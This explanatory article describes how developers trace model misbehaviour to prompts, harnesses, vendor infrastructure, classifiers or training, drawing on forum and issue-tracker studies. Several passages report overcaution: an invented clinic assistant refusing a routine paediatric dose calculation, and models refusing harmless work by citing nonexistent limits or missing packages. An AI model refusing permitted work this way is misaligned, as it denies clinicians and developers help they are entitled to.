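# How developers find out why an AI model misbehaves in their product

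## What stands between a developer's request and the model's answer

A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, that other companies build products on. Most of those companies are downstream developers, meaning they did not train the model and usually cannot look inside it. They send a request to a vendor (the company that trained the model, or one that sells access to it) through an API, a programming interface reached over the internet, and get an answer back. When the model answers wrongly, refuses, or gives worse answers than it did last month, the developer has to work out why from the outside.

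Diagnosis means finding which cause produced a behaviour. Attribution means assigning the behaviour to a layer of the system and to whoever controls that layer. A developer may be sure that the fault lies on the vendor's side without knowing what it is. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) describes an "attribution problem" in measuring performance. Benchmarks score a model and the software around it together, so crediting either one takes a more specific comparison. Blaming either one for a fault takes the same kind of comparison.

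In an invented example, a company sells an assistant to clinics. A nurse photographs a bottle of paracetamol syrup, 120 mg in 5 ml, and asks how many millilitres will give an 18-kilogram child 15 mg per kilogram. The child needs 270 mg, so the answer is 11.25 ml. The assistant has handled such questions for a year. Then the company switches to a newer, cheaper model from the same vendor. Within a day, customers complain that the assistant "won't do doses any more", and their screenshots all show some version of "Sorry, I can't help with this dose."

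### On the developer's side

The nurse's message first reaches the company's own code, including the harness. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) defines a harness as everything around the loop in which a model reasons, calls a tool and reads the result. This includes the tools, memory, permission rules, and policies for retrying, timing out and stopping. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, divide the harness into six interfaces. One converts raw input into something a model can use. Another selects and formats the context: instructions, conversation history, tool descriptions and files. The other four run the loop, carry out actions, store memory, and enforce budgets and permissions. They write the model's output as a sample *y* ~ *M*(· | *c*), where *c* is the context the harness assembled.

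The contents of *c* matter for diagnosis because the model has no access to the nurse's screen or the bottle. If the harness shrinks the photograph until "120 mg" is illegible, or drops it because the conversation has grown long, *c* lacks the strength of the syrup, and no model could do the calculation.

The context also holds the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before the user's messages. The same prompt can affect a new model differently. Suppose the company's prompt has always contained the line "Do not give medical advice". The old model never applied it to arithmetic, but a new one might. OpenAI warns in *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers moving to that family of models, that GPT-6 Astra can be more sensitive to instructions in the files it reads, and that unclear or conflicting guidance may make it stop work early.

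Developers control this layer and can read all of it, at least if they wrote the harness themselves, but it can still change without their noticing. Anthropic's *Release notes* record that on October 21, 2026 the company released client libraries that send a new API version by default. A team that routinely updates its libraries can start sending different requests without editing its own code.

*How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?* (2026) cites a figure of up to sixfold for how much the harness can change a benchmark result when the model stays the same. That figure is an upper end and doesn't show how large the difference usually is. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) found smaller differences when it compared a harness associated with each model's own family against Inspect, a general evaluation framework, on 570 cases run three times each. DeepSeek's model did 4.4 percentage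 points better in its family harness, and GLM's did 6.8 points worse. The data did not settle which harness was better for Claude, GPT or Qwen.

But the averages hide differences on individual cases. If a case counts as solved when at least two of three runs succeeded, results differed between the two Qwen harnesses on 134 of the 570 cases, with 75 solved only in one and 59 only in the other. Some of that is luck between runs, but a developer with one broken case still learns very little from an average difference near zero. Behaviour can also change while the failure rate stays stable. On one group of cases, moving GLM from its family harness to Inspect cut the rate of acting too early from 0.66 to 0.29 and raised the rate of not acting at all from 0.01 to 0.37. The overall failure rate barely changed, but users would have reported quite different faults.

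### Past the API

Once the request leaves the company's servers, the vendor controls every step and the developer sees little of the process. A router picks the machines, and sometimes the model, that will handle the request. Serving software then feeds the text and the photograph to the model.

Developers control which model answers mainly through the model name they request, and only some names refer to a fixed version. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, each model ID refers to one snapshot, a version whose weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) never change. The router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around those weights can change, however, and Anthropic tells developers that if a previously stable ID starts to behave differently, an infrastructure update "is the most likely cause". Other names are meant to refer to different versions over time.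 Google Cloud offers Gemini aliases that switch to each new stable version on release. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company updated the model behind `chat-latest` in June and again in August 2026, and it recommends using a different model in production.

The same log records changes made while a model's name stayed the same. In February 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster without changing the weights. In March it fixed "a small bug" in the component that processes images for GPT-5.4 and told developers that quality might improve for some uses. Before that fix, a developer whose assistant misread labels could easily have blamed the prompts and spent time rewriting them.

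Vendors may also add text of their own. In the October 2025 edition of its *Model Spec* (2025), a public statement of how its models should behave, OpenAI reserved the right to insert system messages into a developer's request and noted that developers might not know of them. Those messages outrank the developer's instructions, which outrank the user's. OpenAI has revised the document since then, including on October 29, 2026, when it reorganised the guidance around five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The broad division of control remains. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the work subject to both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

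Safety classifiers, which are separate systems, also screen requests and answers and can block them or send them to another model. The vendor sets the classifiers' thresholds and can adjust them at any time. A question about a dose might trigger a classifier by accident. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* acknowledges that beneficial life-science work can trigger the company's "bio" category.

If a developer pastes the nurse's question into a vendor's consumer app to see whether the model can answer it, they are testing a different system. In September 2025, OpenAI began trialling a router in ChatGPT that could switch models from one message to the next when a conversation turned sensitive, according to a company statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced.

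### The trained model

Several rounds of training produce a model's weights. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous quantity of text, which gives it most of its knowledge of drugs and arithmetic. Post-training then uses example conversations, practice tasks and graded answers to turn that predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and uses tools. Safety tuning is the part of post-training that makes the model decline or soften certain answers. The resulting caution is in the same weights as the model's skills, with no separate switch, which is much of the reason outsiders find the two hard to tell apart.

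A model's trained caution does not always match what the vendor intended. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons: training can lag behind the written policy, it can accidentally teach the wrong thing, it cannot cover every situation, and a lesson learned in one setting can carry over badly to another. For example, a model trained to be wary of questions about overdoses might also be wary of questions about a children's syrup. OpenAI also points out that a model has only the current interaction to go on, which rarely reveals the user's full situation. The model has to guess whether the person asking is a nurse in a clinic unless something in the context identifies them.

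One set of weights can behave in more than one way, mostly because of context but also because of settings. A model produces probabilities for the next token and the serving software draws from them, so two identical requests can get different answers. The temperature setting controls how often less likely tokens are chosen, and reasoning effort controls how much the model thinks before it answers. OpenAI announced with GPT-5.5 in April 2026 that effort "now defaults to `medium`", so developers who had left it unset got that default when they switched. GPT-6 Astra does not accept the effort level `none`, and OpenAI tells developers to remove the temperature setting whenever effort is set to anything other than `none`. A company that believes it "only changed the model name" may therefore have changed the effort and temperature as well as the model.

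### The way back

The answer returns the same way, through any output classifier and then the harness, which parses it and determines what the nurse will see. The developer receives less than the model generated. According to an article republished by O'Reilly, the major vendors supply only summaries of a model's reasoning and few or none of its token probabilities, which would show how narrowly each word was chosen over the alternatives. A full reasoning trace would show whether the model misread the question or made a mistake in a later step, which is harder to tell from a summary. OpenAI's stated reasons for withholding raw reasoning are competition and the risk that it contains material its policies would not allow in an answer.

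Some useful signals do reach the developer. When one of Anthropic's classifiers declines a request, the developer gets a successful response with the field `stop_reason` set to "refusal" and usually a category. A harness that checks only for errors will treat the response as normal, find no text to display, and perhaps show the user a canned apology. If the developer has set up a fallback, meaning that a different model serves the blocked request, the response includes the name of the model that answered. Anthropic's documentation is less clear about refusals by the model itself. One page describes them as arriving as ordinary text, while a June 2026 billing guide describes them as carrying the same "refusal" marker as a classifier block. A developer who wants to sort refusals by that field needs to check how the model they are using behaves.

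### Six causes, one complaint

Any of the layers could have produced the nurse's apology.

| Cause | What happened to the dose question | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| The company's prompt | The new model applies "Do not give medical advice" to arithmetic | Rewrite the prompt |
| The harness | The photograph no longer reaches the model | Fix the code |
| The vendor's servers | A fault in image processing garbles the label | Report a bug; return to the old snapshot meanwhile |
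| A safety classifier | A biology screen blocks the request | Apply for access, or set up a fallback |
| Trained-in caution | The model declines in its own words | Explain who is asking; report the over-refusal; failing that, change model |
| Lack of ability | The cheaper model misreads small print, and the company's own checks discard its answer | Change model |

Each remedy fixes a different problem. If the fault is a bad line in a company's prompt, and the company switches vendors but keeps the prompt, it pays for the migration and still has the fault. Similarly, applying for access does not fix a problem caused by a lost photograph.

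Some wrong diagnoses make the problem worse. If a classifier is blocking a request and the developer mistakes this for a prompting problem, they may send hundreds of rewordings. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, an organisation whose requests repeatedly score as high-risk can first receive an error and a warning email, then lose access to the model if the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days. The same page directs life-science developers to a special access programme, and a developer in that field would have done better to apply there.

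The worst error in this example is to mistake inability for caution. A developer who believes the model is being timid will coax it until it answers, and remove the check that was discarding its answers. The clinic then gets doses from a model that cannot read the bottle. Making a model more willing to answer does not fix an "execution error", the category in which the October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec listed incorrect medication dosages. The Model Spec kept this category apart from requests where following the instruction would itself cause harm.

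### What "can't" can mean

The reply "I can't help with this dose" can have four distinct causes. The model *cannot* do the task if it fails even when it attempts it and is properly prompted. It *will not* if it has the ability but its training leads it to decline. It *was not allowed to* if something outside the weights stopped it, whether a classifier, a block on the account, or a standing instruction from the vendor or from the company itself. It *was not given what it needed* if the photograph, the child's weight, enough reasoning effort or a working server was missing.

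The model's own wording is poor evidence for any of them, because the same polite sentence fits all four. The lines between them also depend on what the developer has tried. A model that fails at low effort and succeeds at high effort was short of something it needed, so "cannot" is only ever as strong as the attempts behind it. (Testing ability against unwillingness is a subject of its own.)

The company's prompt, too, may forbid the conversion or merely omit that the users are nurses. Some failures can't be attributed to a single component. *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (2026) argues that failures often stem from the harness and not from the model's reasoning alone, though the paper's purpose is to present a method for repairing harnesses. Zhang and colleagues point to reported failures that occur only when a particular model's habits are combined with a particular harness's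 way of parsing text or handling context. Swapping either one removes the fault, so the developer has a working product but still doesn't know whether the model or the harness was responsible.

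## What forum posts and issue trackers show about developers' problems

Developers who cannot find the cause of a problem often describe it in public and ask for help. Since 2024, several research groups have collected and sorted thousands of these posts. The results give a fair idea of what developers struggle with, but a much weaker idea of what caused their problems. Four of the six main studies recorded what developers asked about but not the causes. The other two recorded causes, but they drew on software and models that anyone can download and inspect.

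### Questions about hosted models

In *An Empirical Study on Challenges for LLM Application Developers*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2024) collected 29,057 questions posted up to June 2024 on OpenAI's public forum for developers who use its API, and read a random sample of 2,364. Two annotators built categories from 70% of the sample and then labelled the rest independently. Their agreement was 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

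General questions made up 26.3% of the problems, and most of those were about fitting a model into an existing application. Problems with the API made up 22.9%, including disappointing output and failed calls (8.7%), error messages (7.5%) and choosing parameters (6.7%). Particular tasks, such as text or image generation, accounted for 19.9%, while 15.4% of the problems concerned costs, limits, rules and privacy. Building plugins and custom versions of ChatGPT accounted for 12.1%. Prompts were the smallest category, at 3.4%.

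These categories describe what a post is about, so they don't show how many faults prompts cause. One developer in the sample had built a chatbot to answer questions from a collection of documents about schools. When a user asked about a particular student's curriculum, the bot picked a school at random and said the student went there. The developer then removed the earlier conversation from the request, left the system prompt and documents unchanged, and got the correct reply, that the bot could not answer. This small ablation (removing one component at a time to see what changes) pointed to the conversation history that the harness was adding. The study filed the post under "integration with custom applications", so its totals don't reflect this finding.

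Stack Overflow, a general question-and-answer site for programmers, has similar limits as a source. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of OpenAI API Discussions on Stack Overflow*, gathered 5,101 posts by their tags and kept the 2,874 that concerned OpenAI's interfaces. Two of the researchers sorted these by interface. The chat interface accounted for 44.2%, embeddings (which turn text into numbers for searching) for 17.7%, audio for 10.7%, the Assistants interface for 10.0% and fine-tuning for 8.4%. Four smaller categories covered image generation, code generation, the actions of custom GPTs, and everything else. Within each category, a statistical topic model grouped the posts by the words in their titles. Titles are enough to separate "model migration" from "context management", but people write them before they know the cause of their problem, so the groups don't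 reliably show causes.

In *Developer Challenges on Large Language Models*, Alam, Mittal and colleagues (2024) used topic models to automatically group 8,593 posts from Stack Overflow and 26,474 from the forum. Their third-largest Stack Overflow topic, with 606 posts, is mainly about OpenAI Gym, a toolkit for training agents in games and simulations, rather than language models, because the researchers included everything tagged "openai".

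They also sorted 1,918 Stack Overflow posts by hand according to the type of question, which is more relevant to diagnosis. About 60% asked how to do something and 22% asked why something was happening. The share of "why" questions was higher in posts about API usage (29%) and about running Llama, Meta's family of downloadable models, on graphics processors (40%).

### Refusals and falling quality

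Only one of the studies has a separate category for refusals. Hou, Zhao and Wang (2024), in *Voices from the Frontier*, sampled 886 threads from the OpenAI forum and found that 717 concerned developers' problems. Of these, 291 were about the API or ChatGPT. About four of the 291 (1.4%) involved over-refusal, where the model declined a harmless request. About 27 (9.2%) were complaints that output had got worse, and about 23 (7.9%) were complaints that the API and ChatGPT behaved differently.

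Few of the refusals Hou and colleagues describe look like the result of safety tuning. GPT-4 Turbo refused to reorganise some code because of a supposed platform limit, although the job fitted within the model's actual limit. Other models refused to run code because Python packages were supposedly missing. These refusals seem to have come from mistakes about the models' own tools. Refusals to work with "copyrighted material", the subject of another complaint, look more like caution learned in training.

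The count is also too low, because some refusals were counted in other categories. Among the 212 threads about prompting, the "inconsistency and laziness" category, which held 9.4% of the threads, included complaints that ChatGPT stopped completing tasks after a certain number of requests. The biased content category included one developer's report that content restrictions blocked illustrations of Eid al-Adha with Islamic symbols but allowed Christmas and Easter ones. In a separate forum study, Chen and colleagues put prompts that broke the content policy under "regulation", along with questions about whether developers may sell the images they generate. That category made up 3.0% of all problems. The two topic-model studies have no category for refusals or content filtering.

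None of this shows how often models refuse. Developers working on medicine or security may also be reluctant to publish the prompts that a model declined, which would leave fewer public reports in the fields where refusals are most likely.

Many developers complained on the forum that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had deteriorated over several months, especially through the API. The vendor may have changed something, but a longer conversation or an edited prompt could give the same impression, and the study did not test which was responsible. Other developers sent identical prompts to ChatGPT and the API and found the API's answers much worse. This does not establish that the model itself is worse, because ChatGPT is a different system from the API, as the trial of a router in ChatGPT showed.

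### Crashes and wrong output in open-weight models

Some developers download a model's weights and run it on their own machines. They also run the serving software that a vendor would otherwise run, and can read its code and logs. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing*, studied what goes wrong in this setup. They started with 5,302 issues (problem reports filed by users) posted before 23 April 2025 on the official GitHub pages of the DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen model families.

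A search for words such as "error", "crash", "slow" and "incorrect" narrowed the set to 2,176 issues. Two researchers removed feature requests, general questions, duplicates and reports in which they could not confirm a failure. That left 705 issues, of which 449 concerned Qwen, 170 Llama and 86 DeepSeek. Two annotators independently labelled the symptom and root cause of each failure, with agreement above 0.9. The table gives their counts.

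| Root cause | Crash | Hang | Wrong output | Slow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment: incompatible libraries or systems | 149 | 4 | 67 | 9 | 229 |
| Environment: insufficient hardware | 36 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 37 |
| Environment: faults in splitting work across processors | 42 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 54 |
| Configuration: wrong settings | 72 | 4 | 63 | 2 | 141 |
| Configuration: wrong calls to the model's code | 32 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 40 |
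| Data: damaged files | 15 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 17 |
| Data: reduced numerical precision | 31 | 0 | 35 | 0 | 66 |
| Software defect: core algorithms | 25 | 2 | 22 | 1 | 50 |
| Software defect: text processing | 10 | 0 | 41 | 0 | 51 |
| Unknown | 19 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 431 | 19 | 239 | 16 | 705 |

Crashes were the most common symptom, at 61%, and about 77% of them were traced to the environment or the configuration. So were 139 of the 239 cases of wrong output (58%), split almost evenly between the two.

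Part of the explanation is that "wrong output" here rarely means a plausible but false answer. In 94 cases the model produced meaningless text, in 46 it repeated itself, in 28 the software mishandled special tokens, and in 19 the answer broke off early. Only 15 cases were failures to follow instructions. One would expect these symptoms from a sound model that receives garbled input or runs on faulty arithmetic.

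The software that runs a trained model has to split text into the same tokens as in training, insert the same markers between the turns of a conversation, do the arithmetic precisely enough, and choose among likely next tokens with sensible settings. The wrong version of a library can break any of these and produce bad text without raising an error, because the model will compute probabilities for whatever tokens it receives.

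In one reported case, an updated tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, no longer worked with vLLM, a widely used serving program. As a result, the model failed to enter its reasoning mode and approached problems incorrectly. From the outside, this looks like a lack of ability, but rewording the prompt would not have fixed it, and switching to a larger model might not have either.

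Reduced precision, or quantisation, works in a similar way. Developers store a model's weights with fewer digits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware, but the rounding can distort the output or stop the program. In one case, a very low temperature setting and a quantised model, either of which might have looked harmless alone, together made a calculation overflow and crashed the program.

Yu and colleagues found that 41 of 51 text-processing defects (80%) produced wrong output, which they call a "signature" of such defects. But those 41 made up only 17% of the 239 wrong outputs. A developer who sees wrong output would cover more than three times as many cases by checking library versions and settings first as by starting with text processing.

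The study also doesn't have enough data to support its conclusion that the main reliability problems do not stem from flaws in the models. Its list of root causes doesn't include a model being unable to do a task or being trained to decline it, so the data can't show how common either cause is. A complaint that a model reasons badly about contracts would probably have been filtered out or placed under another heading. The same is probably true of complaints about refusals, since the search terms did not include "refuse" or "decline".

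The annotators also assigned a cause to every case of wrong output but not to 19 of the crashes, which is odd because crashes usually leave an error message and garbled text usually doesn't. Perhaps the filtering removed reports of bad output that nobody could explain, or the annotators were more willing to infer a cause for bad output from the discussion. They worked from logs, screenshots and maintainers' comments, and the paper does not describe them reproducing the failures. High agreement between two annotators shows that they understood a thread the same way, but the thread could still be wrong about the cause.

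An earlier study, *Demystifying Issues, Causes and Solutions in LLM Open-Source Projects* (Cai, Liang and colleagues, 2024), seems to contradict the finding that models rarely cause the problems. It sampled 994 closed issues from 15 projects, such as LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models. "Model issue" was the largest category, at 24.6%, followed by component and parameter issues at 9.3% each and unsatisfactory answers at 8.3%. Prompt issues made up 3.6%, close to their share in the forum study. Model problems were also among the most common causes, along with configuration and connection faults.

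The studies disagree at least partly because they label problems differently. Cai and colleagues classify the message "InstructorEmbedding is not found" as a model architecture problem, though it reads like a missing software component. They classify a test script that broke when OpenAI released a new client library as a model updating problem. Yu's team would probably have called both incompatible libraries. When a user of Ollama, a program for running models locally, complained that there was "no context between questions", Cai and colleagues attributed it to the model's short memory, but the user would have seen the same behavior if the software had failed to resend the earlier questions.

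Wrong output may be growing in importance as the software matures. Its share of reported failures rose from 21% for the original Qwen to 40% for Qwen2.5, and from 14% for Llama 2 to 29% for Llama 3, while the share of crashes in Llama reports fell from 81% to 62%. If installation keeps getting easier, more of the remaining reports will describe failures that produce no error message.

### Whether access to the weights helps

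A developer who runs an open-weight model can replace one library, rerun the same request and see whether the fault disappears. Someone using a hosted model can't do that to the vendor's servers, so they probably settle for a workaround more often. Yu's annotators assigned a cause to 685 of their 705 failures (97%), but this is weak support because they had already discarded reports in which they could not confirm a failure, and no study of hosted models recorded causes for comparison.

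Several of the studies measure how often askers accept an answer to their question and how long that answer takes to arrive. On Stack Overflow, open-weight models have no clear advantage on these measures.

| Topic on Stack Overflow | Study | No accepted answer | Median wait for an accepted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's chat interface | Chen and colleagues | 74.9% | 5.6 hours |
| OpenAI's Assistants interface | Chen and colleagues | 83.0% | 39.9 hours |
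| API usage | Alam and colleagues | 75.0% | 10.5 hours |
| Training with frameworks such as Hugging Face | Alam and colleagues | 63.4% | 14.1 hours |
| Llama and graphics processors | Alam and colleagues | 85.1% | 55.8 hours |
| Agents and their tools | Alam and colleagues | 90.6% | 36.5 hours |

Questions about running Llama went unresolved more often than questions about API usage, and answers took about five times as long. Questions about training with open frameworks got an accepted answer more often than either, but the wait was slightly longer than for API usage. The type of task seems to matter at least as much as whether developers have the model's weights. Llama questions are probably harder to answer because a fault in a local installation may depend on one person's graphics card, drivers and library versions, whereas anyone with an account can repeat a faulty API call. Being able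 to inspect the whole system helps a developer who knows where to look, but it doesn't much help someone trying to diagnose the fault remotely.

The waiting times cover only the minority of questions that got an accepted answer, and some are based on very few questions. The longest median wait in the Stack Overflow study was 583 hours, for questions about the interface that custom versions of ChatGPT use to call outside services. That category had about 40 posts, and 94.9% of them had no accepted answer, so the median comes from roughly two questions.

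An accepted answer doesn't necessarily mean that the cause is known. Some developers using hosted models in these studies did find the cause. One got an error because the code used `choice` where the response contained `choices`. Another had sent a request to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, with the wrong method and address. Both faults were in the developers' own code, so they could correct them and see the errors go away.

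Where the fault seemed to lie with OpenAI, developers more often worked around it. Some found that the Assistants interface kept following instructions from assistants they had deleted. They gave new assistants different names and reworded and expanded the instructions, but didn't learn why the old ones persisted. Others found that the API rejected valid images at random. They suspected certain JPEG file structures and passed the images through another company's service first. These few cases fit the idea that developers using hosted models end up with workarounds, but nobody has counted how typical they are. They also suggest that the need for a workaround depends on whether the developer controls the faulty layer, and developers using a hosted model still control the prompt and the harness.

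Yu and colleagues argue that their findings should carry over to closed models because these depend on much the same software and hardware, though they had no data from such models. If they are right, the environment faults in Yu's table could also occur when a vendor runs the model. A library mismatch on the vendor's servers could produce the same meaningless or repetitive text, and the developer would have no version number to check.

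### Who posts, and why issues close

People who post on a forum are a small and unusual share of its users. The OpenAI forum had 722,389 registered users by June 2024, according to Chen and colleagues. A breakdown by Hou and colleagues a month later covers about 44,700 people who had posted, or roughly one in sixteen registered users. Seventy-five of them, who held the forum's highest trust level, wrote 15% of all posts.

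Many problems never reach a forum because developers solve them alone, take them to a vendor's private support, or give up. Some faults go unnoticed because the model's answers look reasonable. Interviews and laboratory studies can uncover some of these cases, which post counts miss. Posting habits are also changing. Stack Overflow questions about OpenAI's interfaces fell from 1,456 in 2023 to 1,208 in 2024, and the researchers suggest that developers had begun to ask AI tools instead. If so, the remaining public questions may be the ones those tools couldn't answer.

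The studies' sampling methods skew their results in different directions. Hou and colleagues kept only threads without an accepted answer, which favours hard or neglected problems, while Cai and colleagues kept only closed issues, which should favour solved ones. Comparing the two studies would make hosted models look harder to diagnose even if they were not.

Measures of difficulty are just as uncertain. Only 9% of questions in the 2024 forum study had an accepted answer, but the asker has to mark an answer as accepted, and many people leave once their code works. In the same study, 54% of questions drew fewer than three replies. The paper treats this as a sign of difficulty but also states that an easy question may need only one reply.

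The posts in these six studies date from April 2025 or earlier, so they predate GPT-6 and the other current models. They also miss most of developers' experience with coding agents, including the April 2026 issue about Anthropic's Claude Code. The closest figures come from Alam and colleagues, who found that agents and their tools had the highest share of unresolved questions of any topic they identified on Stack Overflow, although that topic contained only 196 posts.

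A closed issue in a tracker may not have been solved. Some projects automatically close issues after a long silence, and Cai and colleagues found that maintainers had closed others because they were a low priority. Some discussions were too vague, and some problems too complex, to yield a cause. A closed issue is useful for diagnosis when someone in the thread changed one thing and reported that the failure stopped.

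## How developers form and test explanations

Forum posts show what developers asked once they were stuck. To learn what they do before then, researchers have interviewed them and watched them work. The studies describe much the same cycle, in which a developer notices bad output, collects examples, guesses a cause, changes something and judges the result.

*What Did My AI Learn?* (Cabrera et al., 2022) describes a version of this cycle. People look at individual outputs, group the ones that seem alike, form a hypothesis about the model and then look for evidence. Ten data scientists tried a tool designed around these steps while choosing an image-captioning model, and the researchers found that the tool suited how the participants thought. But because the tool led them through the steps, the study can't show that people follow them unprompted.

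Later studies come closer to the work of downstream developers. Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, asked ten people without AI expertise to improve a cooking chatbot by editing its prompt. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Prompts Are Programs Too!*, interviewed 20 programmers, with a median of eight and a half years' experience, about prompts they had built into software. For a follow-up, Liang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts*, reused 16 interviews from the same project, watched eight developers change their own prompts, and surveyed 50 people, including those eight. Because the last two studies share interviews, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be.

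### Noticing a problem and collecting cases

In the 2024 interviews, 13 of the 20 programmers described learning how a model behaves by reading individual outputs, and 11 by looking at metrics. Reading outputs can reveal faults that a score hides, but it also tempts people to generalise from one run. Zamfirescu-Pereira's participants tended to take one good reply as proof that a prompt worked and one bad reply as proof that the model couldn't do what they wanted.

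Suppose the clinic's assistant randomly declines one in ten questions about doses. A developer who tries a single question will probably see no problem and tell the customers that nothing is wrong. Another developer who tests the same assistant and happens to get a refusal may report that it no longer answers questions about doses at all.

Collecting more cases would help, but some developers do this more than others. One developer in the 2025 study, who was building a financial classifier whose answers were either right or wrong, plotted the errors on a heat map and saved the failing cases in a separate file. Developers in the study whose software wrote free text or acted as an agent were less likely to sort their failures, and mostly changed the prompt by trial and error.

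The usual mistake at this stage is to collect unrepresentative examples, often only failures. If every failed dose question included a photograph, developers may suspect the photographs until they check the successful questions and find that those had photographs too. Developers are aware that examples can be unrepresentative. Of the survey's 50 questions, only "How representative are the examples?" ranked among both the most frequent and the most useful to have answered, at 90% on each measure. Those percentages exclude respondents who had already rated the broader task as neither frequent nor worth getting help with, so they overstate how common the concern is among developers in general.

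A case is also much less useful if nobody recorded what produced it. One developer was testing a game-playing agent on several models and wanted to go back to the earlier model. He or she couldn't remember which it was and had to look it up in the project's GitHub history. Another worried about running a different prompt from the one the team had agreed on.

### Guessing a cause

Developers look for the cause in the prompt more often than anywhere else. In the survey by Liang and colleagues, 63% said they always or often debug by reading the prompt, and 45% said they always or often examine the code, inputs and other material outside it. The prompt is a sensible place to start because it is short, readable and easy to change, but it is not necessarily the most likely cause. The game-playing agent, for example, had faults that rewording the prompt could not have fixed, because the surrounding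 code passed it information about hidden levels.

Sometimes a model misbehaves because the prompt leaves out something its writer took for granted. Seven of the 20 programmers interviewed in 2024 described wrong actions that came from vague or conflicting requirements rather than a model error. One said that people can "read between the lines" but a model needs more specific instructions.

The best-known error is treating the model like a person. Participants in Zamfirescu-Pereira's study gave instructions as they would to a human helper, and some were reluctant to repeat themselves or supply examples, though both can help. One participant in *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024), a study of people seeking help with software, made the opposite mistake and thought the assistant worked like a search engine. Both assumptions lead to bad guesses. Someone who thinks of the model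 as a colleague may blame a short answer on laziness, while someone who thinks of it as a search engine may keep swapping keywords.

Developers find it hard to stop comparing models to people because the comparison sometimes leads to prompts that work. One programmer had already asked for explanations of code suited to a sixth grader, but wanted them shorter. Adding that sixth graders "don't really like reading" made the answers shorter. The addition was useful, but it doesn't show that the model was considering a child's patience, because the word "short" might have worked just as well.

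Some developers ask the model why it did something. Five of the 20 programmers had a model generate explanations, and one said it helped to see the model's "thought process". In the later survey, 24% said they always or often asked for such explanations. As Liang and colleagues point out, these explanations don't necessarily reflect the process that produced the answer. Developers can use them as ideas to test, but not as a diagnosis, because they come from the same model whose behavior is in question.

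Even experienced programmers seem unsure of these guesses. Eleven of the 20 said they weren't always confident that they understood how a model would behave. The programmers also disagreed about whether to put worked examples in prompts. Nine included them to improve results, while three avoided them because they thought the model would copy them too closely. Both groups could be right about their own model and task, so advice from another team may not apply.

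### Changing something

Six of the interviewed programmers described what the researchers call "shotgun debugging", making more or less random changes until the fault goes away. This can be a reasonable way to fix a product quickly, but it is a poor way to find the cause, particularly if the developer changes several things at once.

Suppose the clinic's developer deletes "Do not give medical advice", raises the reasoning effort and stops shrinking photographs all at once, and the refusals stop. Any of the three changes might have stopped them, and the other two may be adding cost or risk for no benefit. To find out, the developer has to undo the changes one at a time.

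Testing each change separately costs money, so one programmer saved up small edits and evaluated them together. Separate tests can also miss interactions between changes. Another programmer found that two changes that each worked well could combine into "a terrible experience for unexplainable reasons". A developer who suspects an interaction needs to compare four versions: one with neither change, two with one change each, and one with both.

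The results of changing the model are particularly hard to interpret. One participant said that a minor model update "broke almost everything" and forced the team to rewrite many prompts. Another had code that extracted answers by matching a fixed text pattern, and it failed when a different model formatted its output differently. To users, the new model would have looked incapable, though its answers might have been good.

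### Judging the result

When developers check whether a change worked, they may again generalise from one run, and the temptation is stronger because they want the fix to succeed. If a prompt fails 30% of the time and the edit has no effect, three test runs will still all pass 34% of the time. The chance of every run passing falls below 5% only with nine or more runs.

More runs won't help if the standard for a good answer keeps changing. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) asked nine practitioners to write automatic checks for a model that picked out well-known names from 100 tweets. As the participants graded the answers, they changed their minds about what counted as good, which the researchers call criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing unexpected kinds of error, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria.

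Two participants began by failing any answer that contained anything other than a proper noun. After seeing more answers, they wanted to pass those whose items were mostly proper nouns. One of the two also admitted to giving bad grades twice just to stay consistent with earlier ones.

Changing a standard after looking at the evidence is often sensible, and one participant said of the task, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." But a changed standard spoils a before-and-after comparison. If a developer grades 20 answers on Monday, edits the prompt and grades 20 more on Tuesday by a looser standard, a useless edit can look like a fix. The developer can avoid this by mixing the old and new answers and grading them without knowing which is which.

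The participants had at most 40 minutes, but the researchers doubt that more practice would have settled their standards, because participants were adapting their standards to the answers they saw, and a new prompt or model would produce new answers. That seems right for a matter of taste like tone. It's less convincing for the syrup dose, because the correct dose is 11.25 ml regardless of how many answers the developer has read.

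Many teams now use a second model as the grader, but it doesn't always apply the written standard consistently. One programmer in the 2024 interviews estimated that about a tenth of failed tests were due to grader error.

### Which findings carry over to agents

Zamfirescu-Pereira's participants worked with GPT-3, and most of the 2024 interviews were about GPT-4-generation models. Liang and colleagues expected some of their findings to become outdated. They thought prompts might become less fragile as models improved, but that developers would still have trouble locating faults and have to run a model to learn how it behaved.

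The 2025 observations mostly support the second half of that forecast. Four of the eight developers were building agents, and they still compared outputs by eye, lost track of versions and guessed at causes. Agents also made the work harder in other ways. One developer spent more than 55 minutes of a session studying the code that assembled a coding agent's context to work out how to shorten that context. The developer of the game-playing agent could tell whether it had finished a level, but found it hard to say whether a failed run had gone better than the previous one.

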